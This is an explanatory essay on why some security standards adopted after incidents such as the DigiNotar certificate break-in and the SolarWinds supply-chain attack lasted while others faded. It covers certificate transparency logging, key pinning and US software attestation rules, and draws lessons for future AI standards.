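# How past security incidents shaped which technical standards lasted, and what that predicts for AI

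## Incidents, standards and what it means for a standard to last

A technical standard is a written set of requirements for building, testing, documenting or operating a system. Many standards exist for routine reasons, such as making one company's plug fit another's socket. A good number of computer security standards exist because an intruder got into something important and a government or an industry responded with new requirements. Governments and AI companies are now writing requirements for how to test AI models and what to publish about them, so it is useful to know what happened to the earlier ones.

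That fate has varied widely. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital credentials by which a web browser recognises a genuine website. Over the following years, browser makers began to refuse certificates missing from public logs, and nearly every public website now has a logged one. In December 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American supplier of network-management software. The US government later required attestations, signed statements that a software producer follows certain secure practices, before federal agencies could use the producer's products. On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget ended that requirement by rescinding the two memoranda behind it. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the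 stated reason, that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The new memorandum, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), places responsibility on the head of each agency.

Both incidents alarmed the people who run networks, and both attacks went through a supplier that everyone downstream trusted. Severity alone can't explain why one requirement became routine while the other lasted little more than three years.

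### Who writes standards, and how they become compulsory

Private bodies write most standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons for AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also write standards, and Europe has three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). The US also has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency founded in 1901 that has no regulatory powers.

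O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about AI safety, describe the usual American path from industry practice to law. Specialists in an industry converge on a good practice, a private body turns it into a standard by committee and consensus, and a law or regulation later refers to that standard. In the European Union, a broadly worded law often comes first and the detailed standards follow. They acknowledge that relying on private bodies has drawbacks, because industry employees fill many of the seats, the work is slow and the public has little say. Government can be slower still. Speakers at the workshop that Narayanan and colleagues describe said a new US workplace-safety rule takes 10 to 12 years.

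Trade law defines a standard as voluntary. The World Trade Organization uses "technical regulation" for compulsory requirements, according to the definitions reproduced in a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022). In everyday usage, "standard" covers both. In that broader sense, a mandate is a standard that a law, a purchaser or a company that others depend on has made compulsory.

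The obvious way to get a standard followed is by law, which can require compliance or reward it. As the legal scholar Choi recounts in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewarded compliance by giving businesses a defence against data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised framework such as NIST's.

The government can spread standards through what it buys. A supplier that wants federal customers must meet federal standards, and once it has built a compliant product, it may well sell the same one to everybody else. Choi's history of NIST describes one case where this worked and one where it failed. In 1977 the agency published the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling sensitive data, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. NIST also told federal agencies to use only approved programming languages,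 expecting the government's purchasing power to influence the rest of the industry. But approving each language took years, and Microsoft, Apple and others went ahead with more capable unapproved ones. Choi writes that "noncompliance became the norm" among software developers, and NIST dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s.

A dominant company can impose a standard without a law or a budget. No law requires website owners to satisfy Google, but a site that Chrome blocks loses much of its audience. The payment-card networks have similar power over shops, which must follow the card industry's security standard to accept cards.

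### Why incidents open a window for rules

Political scientists have a well-developed account of when new rules arrive, beginning with John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington. Kingdon described separate streams of activity: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas not yet put to use, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Now and then the streams come together and a "policy window" opens. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who promote particular solutions, sometimes for years, then hurry to attach those solutions to a current problem. The opportunity is often brief, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*.

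A worsening statistic or a disaster can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland defined the disaster version, the "focusing event", more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm is or could be concentrated on a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Security breaches only partly fit this definition. Intruders may stay in a network for months, so the sudden event is the disclosure, and the victims may have nothing in common except that they bought the same product.

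Birkland speaks only of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will matter. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls the theory "retrodictive" because observers learn how focal an event was by watching what follows. Birkland's own studies looked for effects over two years. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly seize American attention and do not often change policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience with a problem has to build up first. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that a dramatic shift of attention may bring dramatic policy change only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem.

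Because the window after a breach is short and few people can design a good standard in a few months, the standard adopted is most likely to be one that somebody had already written, for this problem or another. It may suit the incident well or badly. Birkland describes how opponents use delay, slowing the process until people are less alarmed and start discussing costs.

All of this concerns how a rule gets adopted. Kingdon built the framework to explain agenda-setting, and researchers extended it to later stages of policymaking only afterwards. A recent review, *Policy Implementation and the Multiple Streams Framework*, acknowledges that the framework's users "often overlook implementation". A new law also doesn't show that anyone learned anything. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes. The political scientists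 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones do have a theory of stability, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In their theory, a "policy monopoly" controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it, and policy does not change until the monopoly breaks down. This helps explain why old arrangements resist change, but it is less useful for predicting whether a new requirement will last.

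Eric Patashnik came closer to that question in *Reforms at Risk*, a book about what happened to major American reforms after they were enacted. In the Watson Institute interview *Healthy change* (2016), he stresses "positive feedback", in which a law encourages groups to defend it, much as older Americans regard Social Security as an earned right. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, takes from the book that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made. Security standards rarely have such a group to defend them. They prevent break-ins, which benefits many people slightly without their knowing it, while the cost falls on firms that do notice it. If Patashnik is right, we should expect most security mandates to erode.

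### Adoption, effect and survival

A claim that a standard lasted has to specify what lasted. *Adoption* is the share of parties covered by the standard that comply with it. *Effect* is whether systems or decisions change as a result. *Survival* is whether the covered parties still practise the requirement five years later.

Suppose an intruder enters a water utility through the remote-access account of an engineer who retired long ago. The state then requires each of its 400 water utilities to submit a signed list of its remote-access accounts every January. In the first year 392 of them do, so adoption is 98 per cent. But no official reads the lists, the rule does not require anyone to close an account, and the clerks who compile the lists have no authority to do so. The retired engineer's login still works and the rule has changed no manager's decisions, so its effect is zero. Utilities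 may keep sending the lists for twenty years, in which case the rule would also score highly on survival.

If the login software instead refused any account whose holder had not signed for it that January, the retired engineer would not sign and the account would stop working. That refusal is an enforcement point, a place where non-compliance is detected and has an automatic or certain consequence. The original version produced compliance only on paper. A lasting practice must be adopted, have an effect and survive.

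The five-year mark is a convention, though it has some support. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examines why some protocols, the technical rules computers use to communicate, caught on and others did not. It advises waiting 5 to 10 years before calling an average protocol a failure, since every protocol starts with no users. It also distinguishes between equipment that supports a protocol, equipment that has it switched on, and actual use. A protocol can stall at any of these points, so counting only the equipment that supports it would overstate adoption.

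The trouble at the water utilities is an example of what organisational researchers call decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes two forms of it. In the familiar form, an organisation announces a policy and does not follow it. In the other, which the article describes as more prevalent and more consequential, the organisation follows the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. The article predicts that organisations in the second situation will grow more complicated, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals, because they are monitoring activities whose connection to results is unclear.

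In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter. Six researchers went line by line through a US standard for protecting federal tax information, and smaller groups of them did the same for standards covering card payments and the electric grid. They logged 148 security concerns, including vague requirements, outdated technology and poor protection of sensitive data. Four compliance specialists then reviewed 49 of these, confirmed 36 from experience, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. That rate may not hold for all 148, because the researchers gave priority to the highest risks when choosing which to send, and there were only four reviewers. Still, the reviewers' jobs depended on the standards, so they had little reason to disparage them.

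The same paper describes organisations that do their compliance work just before an audit and let it lapse until the next one. It also notes that auditors certified the retailer Target as meeting the card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. One partner organisation had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance. This complicates Patashnik's point about constituencies, because the people a mandate employs can become a constituency for it, and they may help it survive whether or not it has any effect.

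Even effect measures only a change in a system or a decision. Whether attacks became rarer is much harder to establish, because attacks that a standard prevented can't be counted.

### Three possible causes

Three conditions might separate the requirements that last from the rest. Each is a hypothesis, and evidence could sink any of them.

The hypothesis about existing tools is that a requirement lasts when working, affordable tools for meeting it are available on the day it takes effect. Thaler and Aboba found that freely available code often mattered more to a protocol's success than any technical consideration. Choi's history also supports the hypothesis. NIST's early computing standards described technology already in use, whereas later ones prescribed how people should ideally write software, and much of that guidance was not followed. In 1976 the agency issued detailed guidelines for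 documenting computer programs, but at a workshop on documentation six years later it admitted that many software users were not familiar with them. It would count against the hypothesis if requirements with ready tools faded as often as those without, or if some requirements lasted although their tools arrived years late.

A clear owner is one identifiable body that maintains the standard, hears complaints about it and revises it as technology changes. Stevens and colleagues found no clearly defined process for reporting flaws in any of the standards they examined, which suggests that errors can easily persist. If standards without a clear owner last as well as those with one, ownership does not matter much. Ownership alone cannot make a standard last, because NIST owned both the encryption standards that lasted and the documentation guidelines that did not.

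A standard is enforced when an enforcement point exists and operates. NIST's language rules were formally compulsory, with a strict procedure for exemptions, but the agency eventually conceded that informal, unwritten waivers had become necessary. Thaler and Aboba offer a serious counterargument to the enforcement hypothesis, that success comes most easily when the people who must do the work are also the people who benefit most. Where that is true, penalties may add little. A voluntary standard that lasted would count against the hypothesis, as would a standard that faded despite real penalties.

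These conditions tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate. A regulator can more easily punish a firm for lacking a tool that it could have bought, and an owner with a budget can pay somebody to write the tool. The conditions may also depend on whether compliance can be checked. Choi attributes the unusual success of the encryption standards to their narrowness: an encryption algorithm does one job, mathematicians can compare its strength with a rival's, and a laboratory can check whether a product implements it correctly. Few software requirements are like that. If nobody can check compliance, it is hard to see how anyone could automate or enforce it.

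### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from six histories in computer security: the public logging of web certificates, the secure-software rules that followed SolarWinds, the repair of a flaw found in 2008 in the domain name system (the internet's address book), payment-card security, duties to report breaches, and government evaluation of secure computers since 1983. Each includes at least one written requirement and a public record long enough to judge it by. The attestation rule that followed SolarWinds was repealed before its fifth year, which is enough to show that it did not last as a mandate.

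The set necessarily includes both requirements that lasted and requirements that faded. Narayanan and colleagues drew their lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices, fields they picked as examples of well-established standards. That selection can show what successful standards have in common, but it is a poor guide to whether the failures had those features too. The domain name flaw and the card industry are especially useful here because each produced two different responses to much the same threat. The domain name flaw led to two technical remedies, and the card industry introduced chip cards and annual security assessments. Comparing the two responses within each case holds the shock roughly constant.

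Six cases cannot prove a law. Three conditions, each present or absent, make eight combinations, so six cases leave at least two unobserved. Patashnik's book also rests on six case studies, and Thaler and Aboba, who used eight, caution that some of their success factors also appear in failed designs. The cases are also skewed towards memorable ones, since a rule that a committee drafted after a breach and quietly dropped leaves little history to study. Most of the outcomes were known before anyone matched these causes to them, which makes a good fit too easy to find. Forecasts about AI standards with dates attached are a harder test because they can turn out wrong.

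## The DigiNotar break-in and public logging of web certificates

A web certificate is a file that ties a site's name to a cryptographic key that only the site's owner should hold. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the requester controls the site. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, and if the signature traces back to one of them, the browser connects without a warning.

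In 2011 a browser trusted about 600 certificate authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Any of them could sign a certificate for any website. A bank therefore gained little by choosing its own authority carefully, because a forger could attack a careless one and browsers would accept the forged certificate. The forger also had to intercept the victim's traffic, which anyone with access to an internet provider's equipment can do.

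### Forty days of silence

The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and produced the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT for the Dutch government, reconstructed these dates. On 19 July a routine check found certificates with no matching entry in DigiNotar's records. Staff revoked the ones they could find, called in a security company and, by the end of the month, believed the incident was over. On 28 July they learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the validity of a fraudulent certificate, but they still made no announcement.

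The news came out on 28 August because a Gmail user in Iran posted a question on a Google support forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and a certificate signed by DigiNotar had failed it. Other browsers had no such check. Attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several can share an address and some older browsers never make this check.

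Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 fraudulent certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, and DigiNotar kept its activity logs on those same servers, where the investigators found signs of tampering. Since nobody could say exactly which certificates to revoke, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its owner, VASCO, had at first expected the effect of the break-in on the certificate business "to be minimal", as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported.

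The Dutch government had used DigiNotar too. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that the loss of DigiNotar's certificates stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and from clearing customs electronically. DigiNotar was small, but Comodo, an authority with roughly a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack that March. ENISA remarked that authorities of Comodo's size were arguably too large to fail.

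### DigiNotar had passed its audits

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards for certificate authorities. This certification, issued on 1 November 2010 and valid for three years, was in force throughout the break-in. Yet the Fox-IT investigation found no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging. ENISA noted alongside these failings that an independent auditor had examined the company every year.

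Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepted such audits as a condition of trust. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a post to Mozilla's public mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting them from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Mozilla had no answer yet. Another contributor, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested that the standard might have allowed a company with major weaknesses to pass, that DigiNotar might have hidden things from the auditors, or that the auditors might have done poor work. The discussion never established which. A contributor with experience as an auditor doubted that outsiders could ever find out, because only other auditors could judge the files. PricewaterhouseCoopers had acknowledged the limits of its audits in an earlier opinion on DigiNotar, signed by de Bruijn (2008), which states that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected".

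The web already had a written standard with annual third-party assessment, and DigiNotar had met it. The easy response would have been to write another standard of the same kind.

### How public logging works

Engineers at Google took a different approach, called Certificate Transparency. Ben Laurie, one of those engineers, assumes that certificate authorities will sometimes fail, since nobody knows how to build a completely secure one. The scheme aims to make it impossible to use a false certificate without showing it to the public. It has four steps.

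1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several public logs. Anyone may run a log, and anyone may read one.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. The authority normally embeds the timestamps in the certificate.
3. The browser checks the timestamps against its own list of approved logs. If they are missing or invalid, it refuses the connection.
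4. Website owners, researchers and browser makers watch the logs for certificates that should not exist.

A log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot alter or delete one without leaving proof. This depends on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change completely if the data changes at all. Take a log with four certificates. The operator hashes each one, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4, then hashes h1 with h2 to get h12 and h3 with h4 to get h34, and then hashes h12 with h34 to get a single root. The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator only has to supply h4 and h12. Anybody can compute h3 from the certificate itself, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine that with h12, and check whether the result equals the published root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, so a log of a billion certificates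 needs only about 30 hashes. A similar list of hashes proves that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

The timestamp is a compromise. Laurie and his colleagues first wanted to put the full proof in every certificate, but a log runs on servers in several places, and these must agree before a proof exists. That could take hours or even days after a fault, and certificate authorities would not accept the delay. A log can issue a timestamp almost immediately, but relying on it means trusting the log's operator for a while. To limit that trust, Chrome required between two and five timestamps for each certificate, including at least one from a log run by Google and at least one from a log run by someone else.

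With logging in place, the intruder would have had to either submit a google.com certificate to a log that Google was reading or hold a certificate that Chrome would refuse. The logs would also have preserved a record outside DigiNotar's own servers, although they would not have kept the intruder out.

### Chrome's staged enforcement

According to *Our Story*, the Certificate Transparency project's own history, Google started its first log in March 2013, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the specification that June, and the certificate authority DigiCert opened the first log outside Google in September. By then, two years after the bankruptcy, Kingdon's policy window would normally have closed. Google did not need an open window because it controlled Chrome and could build the tools first and set deadlines afterwards.

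The first deadline covered extended-validation certificates, for which an authority checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Chrome displayed that organisation's name beside the web address. From early 2015 it withheld the name if the certificate was not properly logged, though the site still loaded. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but Stark, Sleevi and colleagues report in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that most authorities began embedding timestamps only in the month before the deadline. A few rarely embedded them even after it, evidently willing to lose a name display that many users may never have noticed. Verizon's certificate business left timestamps out of 8,550 of the 8,556 extended-validation certificates it issued between January 2015 and July 2018.

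The next stage applied only to Symantec, from 1 June 2016, and the penalty was now a blocked page. In late July 2018 Chrome extended the block to unlogged certificates from every authority if they were issued after 30 April of that year. Apple set a similar rule for certificates issued after 15 October 2018.

### The removal of Symantec

The first stage had exposed an unauthorized certificate from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued an extended-validation certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Because of the 2015 rule, the certificate went into the logs, where Google found it. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported the discovery four days later. Symantec said the certificate was issued during internal testing.

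Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, along with 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Google said it was making Symantec log all its certificates because the company could not count its own mistakes even after an audit.

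In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate company SSLMate, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* counts over 100, some of them for example.com, whose owner had not authorised them. Many traced back to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, records that Symantec supervised such partners mainly by reading their audits. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had for a time used an unlicensed auditor.

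The logs supplied only the first evidence of this, in 2015 and again in 2017, and browser makers got the rest by questioning Symantec in public. Annual audits had covered the same years, but Mozilla admitted that it had not objected to the problems listed in Symantec's 2015 reports when it received them.

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set the timetable. Chrome would start rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and, with small exceptions, all certificates from its old systems in October. Mozilla adopted much the same dates, and Symantec decided to sell the business to DigiCert. ENISA had feared that removing a large authority would cause chaos. Browser makers handled the removal by giving websites more than a year to change supplier. They could allow that long because they were responding to bad practice rather than an attack in progress.

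### Adoption and errors in 2018

Stark and colleagues wanted to know whether logging had spread and how many websites it had broken. Their main source was usage data from Chrome, which had more than two billion installations. They also used error reports that users had agreed to share, the contents of 36 logs, 75 threads from Chrome's help forum, and records from Google's web crawler for three lists of sites, the longest with 1.9 million entries.

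In the week ending 1 February 2018, before Chrome's general logging rule took effect, 63.2 per cent of encrypted connections already complied with its logging policy. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, 54 per cent of those with encryption complied. In the week ending 2 September, after the rule took effect, Chrome required logging on 42.6 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of these complied. Eight of the ten sites that produced the most errors belonged to governments. None of the ten had any timestamps, because their certificate authorities had not yet adopted logging. About half the users who saw a logging error clicked through it, compared with 28 per cent for all bypassable certificate errors.

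Six of the eight authors worked at Google, which had strong reasons to want a good result, though they did publish that unflattering click-through rate. The measurements stop about a month after the general rule began.

They give three reasons for the low error rate and wide adoption. The first is that a few authorities did the work. Once an authority embedded timestamps, all its customers complied, usually without knowing the logs existed. The second is that enforcement came in stages, so mistakes surfaced while they were still small. When the Symantec stage began in 2016, several popular sites failed because they had selected an option, meant for private networks, that removed full domain names from the logged copy. Logging problems made up 1.2 per cent of Chrome's certificate errors that September and 0.3 per cent a month later.

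The third reason is that browser makers could adjust the rules. In February 2017 a cloud outage led a log run by the company Venafi to publish two conflicting versions of its contents. An outside researcher's software detected the conflict. Chrome stopped accepting timestamps the log issued from that point on but still accepted earlier ones. The change affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

Requirements explain only part of the early adoption. Among the top 10,000 sites, 42.4 per cent of those that complied used certificates obtained by Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for millions of sites. Cloudflare logged all of these certificates, although no browser required this for most of them. Stark and colleagues doubt that logging would have spread without support from Google and Cloudflare. But Cloudflare's support extended only to the sites it served, and the certificate authorities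 that waited until December 2014 were clearly responding to a deadline.

### Pinning, the remedy that browsers dropped

Pinning, not logging, caught the DigiNotar forgery. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys it should accept for Google's sites. After 2011, it seemed obvious to offer this protection to every website. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2014) drafted a standard, *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, that would let any website send browsers a list of acceptable keys. The browser would remember the list for a set period and reject any certificate that did not match it, whichever authority had signed it.

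Pinning protected a site that used it correctly better than logging did, because it blocked the forgery instead of revealing it afterwards. But if the owner lost the key, returning visitors could not get in until the pin expired. Laurie had warned while the standard was still a draft that a short pin protects very little and a long one can cause a very long outage. An attacker who gained control of a site for an afternoon could also pin it to their own key and lock the owner out.

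Few sites risked using HTTP Public Key Pinning. In *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, Ristic (2016), who supported the idea, feared that it was "too difficult and too dangerous to use". In October 2017, Chris Palmer, who had helped write the standard, announced Chrome's plan to remove it. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) proposed keeping Chrome's built-in pins only until the browser required logging for all publicly trusted certificates. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* cited very low adoption and the danger of lockouts, and recommended a logging feature instead of pinning. In *intent to unship* (Keeler, 2019), Firefox's developers announced that they also planned to remove the standard.

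Pinning had an owner, working browser support and a strict automatic penalty, but websites faced no penalty for not adopting it. They lost nothing they could see by ignoring pinning, and risked taking themselves offline by adopting it. Logging, by contrast, penalized those who did not take part. Pinning also required delicate work from every site owner, while logging only required the certificate authorities to log certificates and the browsers to check. Because pinning and logging differed in both ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

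### Twelve certificates that nobody was looking for

Chrome can force an authority to publish its certificates, but an unauthorised certificate can still go unnoticed if nobody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare had not authorised any of them. Fina attributed them to internal testing. It revoked nine itself, some within minutes and others after several weeks, and left three in force. The certificates were in the public logs, but no outsider drew attention to them until 1 September 2025, when somebody posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News.

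Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains the delay. The company operates certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, but the alerts did not cover IP addresses and were so noisy that staff had not switched them on for all of Cloudflare's own domains. Two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September, did not reach the right people inside the company. A message to Mozilla's mailing list, Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), reached them, and Fina revoked the last three certificates the next day. In 2015, by contrast, Google had been watching for certificates in its own name, and it found and announced the false google.com certificate within four days.

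Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's did. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that look up addresses, unlike browsers, do not require certificates to be logged, and so could have accepted an unlogged one.

Chrome's general rule had been in force for five years by July 2023. In September 2025 many modern browsers still rejected certificates without proof from at least two logs, and they very probably still do in 2026. The logs have continued to affect decisions since the Symantec case. An alert about an unauthorised certificate for test.com led to the discovery of others from the French authority Certinomis, and Mozilla withdrew its trust in Certinomis in 2019. Logging is a lasting practice by the measures of adoption, effect and survival. One weak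 point is software other than browsers, though Cloudflare has said it is working to extend the check there. Another is website owners who have never set up an alert.

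## The SolarWinds attack and the rules on secure software that followed

The SolarWinds attackers got their own code into the company's genuine product, Orion, whereas DigiNotar's intruder had to forge credentials. Much of the US government used Orion to run its networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, dates the first intrusion to around January 2019. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They began by inserting harmless test code. In February 2020 they added a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, to a file that SolarWinds then shipped in ordinary updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the file stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection, then gathered information about its surroundings and contacted the attackers' servers.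 A security firm found the first evidence in November and announced it in December.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update and that the attackers then compromised fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The update carried SolarWinds' own valid signature, so checking where it came from would not have revealed a problem. Customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly were worse off than those who didn't. The weak point was SolarWinds' build process, which customers could not see. According to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021), a review published in 2020 found that none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recognised practices for managing supply chain risks.

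### From executive order to repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the disclosure. The order required NIST to write guidance on secure software development and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies comply with it. NIST could build on its Secure Software Development Framework, whose first version it had published in April 2020, while the poisoned updates were still going out. It issued version 1.1 in February 2022. This fits the expectation that policymakers favour existing work when a policy window opens.

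OMB issued the mandate on 14 September 2022 in memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022). Agencies had 90 days to list the software it covered, 270 days to collect a signed attestation from each producer of critical software, and a year to collect the rest. On 9 June 2023, two days before the first collection deadline, OMB postponed both collection deadlines in a second memorandum, M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023). Agencies would now have three months for critical software and six months for everything else, starting from the approval of a standard form that was not yet ready.

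The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was responsible for the form, received 110 sets of public comments on its draft, according to Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The final version appeared on 11 March 2024, and a week later CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced an online repository for completed forms. The new deadlines therefore fell in June and September 2024, more than three years after the attack was discovered.

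In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden signed a second order that would have tightened the system. President Trump removed those additions in June. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda with a third, M-26-05. By then, the full requirement had been due for about sixteen months.

### What a supplier signed

The signature had to come from the chief executive or from an employee with authority to bind the company. Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), that person declared, to the best of their knowledge, that the company consistently did the following:

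1. It developed and built the software in secure environments, which meant separating and protecting them, requiring multi-factor authentication, auditing who and what had access, encrypting sensitive data and watching for intruders.
2. It made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
3. It kept records of where its own code and other people's components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
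4. It checked for vulnerabilities before each release and ran a programme through which outsiders could report flaws.

The first commitment addresses the SolarWinds attack directly. But the wording throughout the form is loose enough that two executives could both sign it honestly while running very different operations.

One form could cover a whole company, and it stayed binding for future versions until the supplier gave notice that its practices had changed. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. If a supplier instead attached a report from an approved outside assessor, nobody at the company had to sign. OMB exempted software that anyone can get for free, such as web browsers, because users can't negotiate with the producer. It also exempted the makers of components inside a larger product, and held the producer of the finished product responsible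 for those components.

Suppliers sent the signed form to the agency buying the software, either by email or through CISA's Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA), which the government's data catalogue lists as non-public. Anyone can read a certificate log, but an outside researcher who knew that a supplier's build servers were poorly secured had no general way to find out what its chief executive had signed unless the supplier had posted the form.

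CISA refused incomplete forms, but no rule required anyone to test whether the statements in them were true. An agency could use the software as soon as it had a properly signed form. Agencies could ask for more, such as an outside assessment or technical evidence, if they thought the risk justified it. NIST listed continuous monitoring of a supplier's adherence among the options for riskier purchases.

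A wilfully false statement could be a federal crime, but that threat mattered only if somebody could discover the falsehood and show that the signer knew of it. A missing form had a more immediate consequence on paper, because the agency had to stop using the software unless it asked OMB for an extension or a waiver. The supplier also had to explain which practices it could not attest to, describe how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan.

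This penalty would also hurt the agency imposing it. When Chrome blocks a site with an unlogged certificate, the site loses visitors and Chrome loses very little. But an agency that gives up its payroll software harms itself immediately, while the supplier loses one customer. Few agencies are likely to have chosen that over asking for more time.

### The Pentagon had no list

The clearest evidence on the collection of attestations comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD’s FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025). Auditors asked the Defense Department's chief information officer for a complete inventory of outside software and the attestations for it. In October 2024, after both deadlines for collecting attestations had passed, officials said they had no complete inventory, which had been due in December 2022, and could not estimate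 when they would have the remaining forms. The published report blacks out how many forms they did have. The department agreed to fix the problems.

The Pentagon is an unusually large and complicated buyer, and other agencies may have done better. Wiley Rein reports that agencies were using the form, but neither of OMB's accounts gives a government-wide collection rate. OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) states that 52 per cent of the major agencies had met more than 90 per cent of the milestones under Biden's 2021 order. Those milestones cover the whole order, though, and OMB was reporting on its own programme.

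Other measures adopted after SolarWinds were easier to count. OMB had also told agencies to keep better logs of activity on their systems and to install software that detects intruders on individual machines. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) required agencies to report at least 90 per cent of government-supplied equipment through an automated monitoring programme. CISA would compare the automated count of detection tools with the figures that officials had entered by hand. The guidance also offered new metrics for each agency's progress on attestations. It is dated 15 January 2025, five days before the administration ended.

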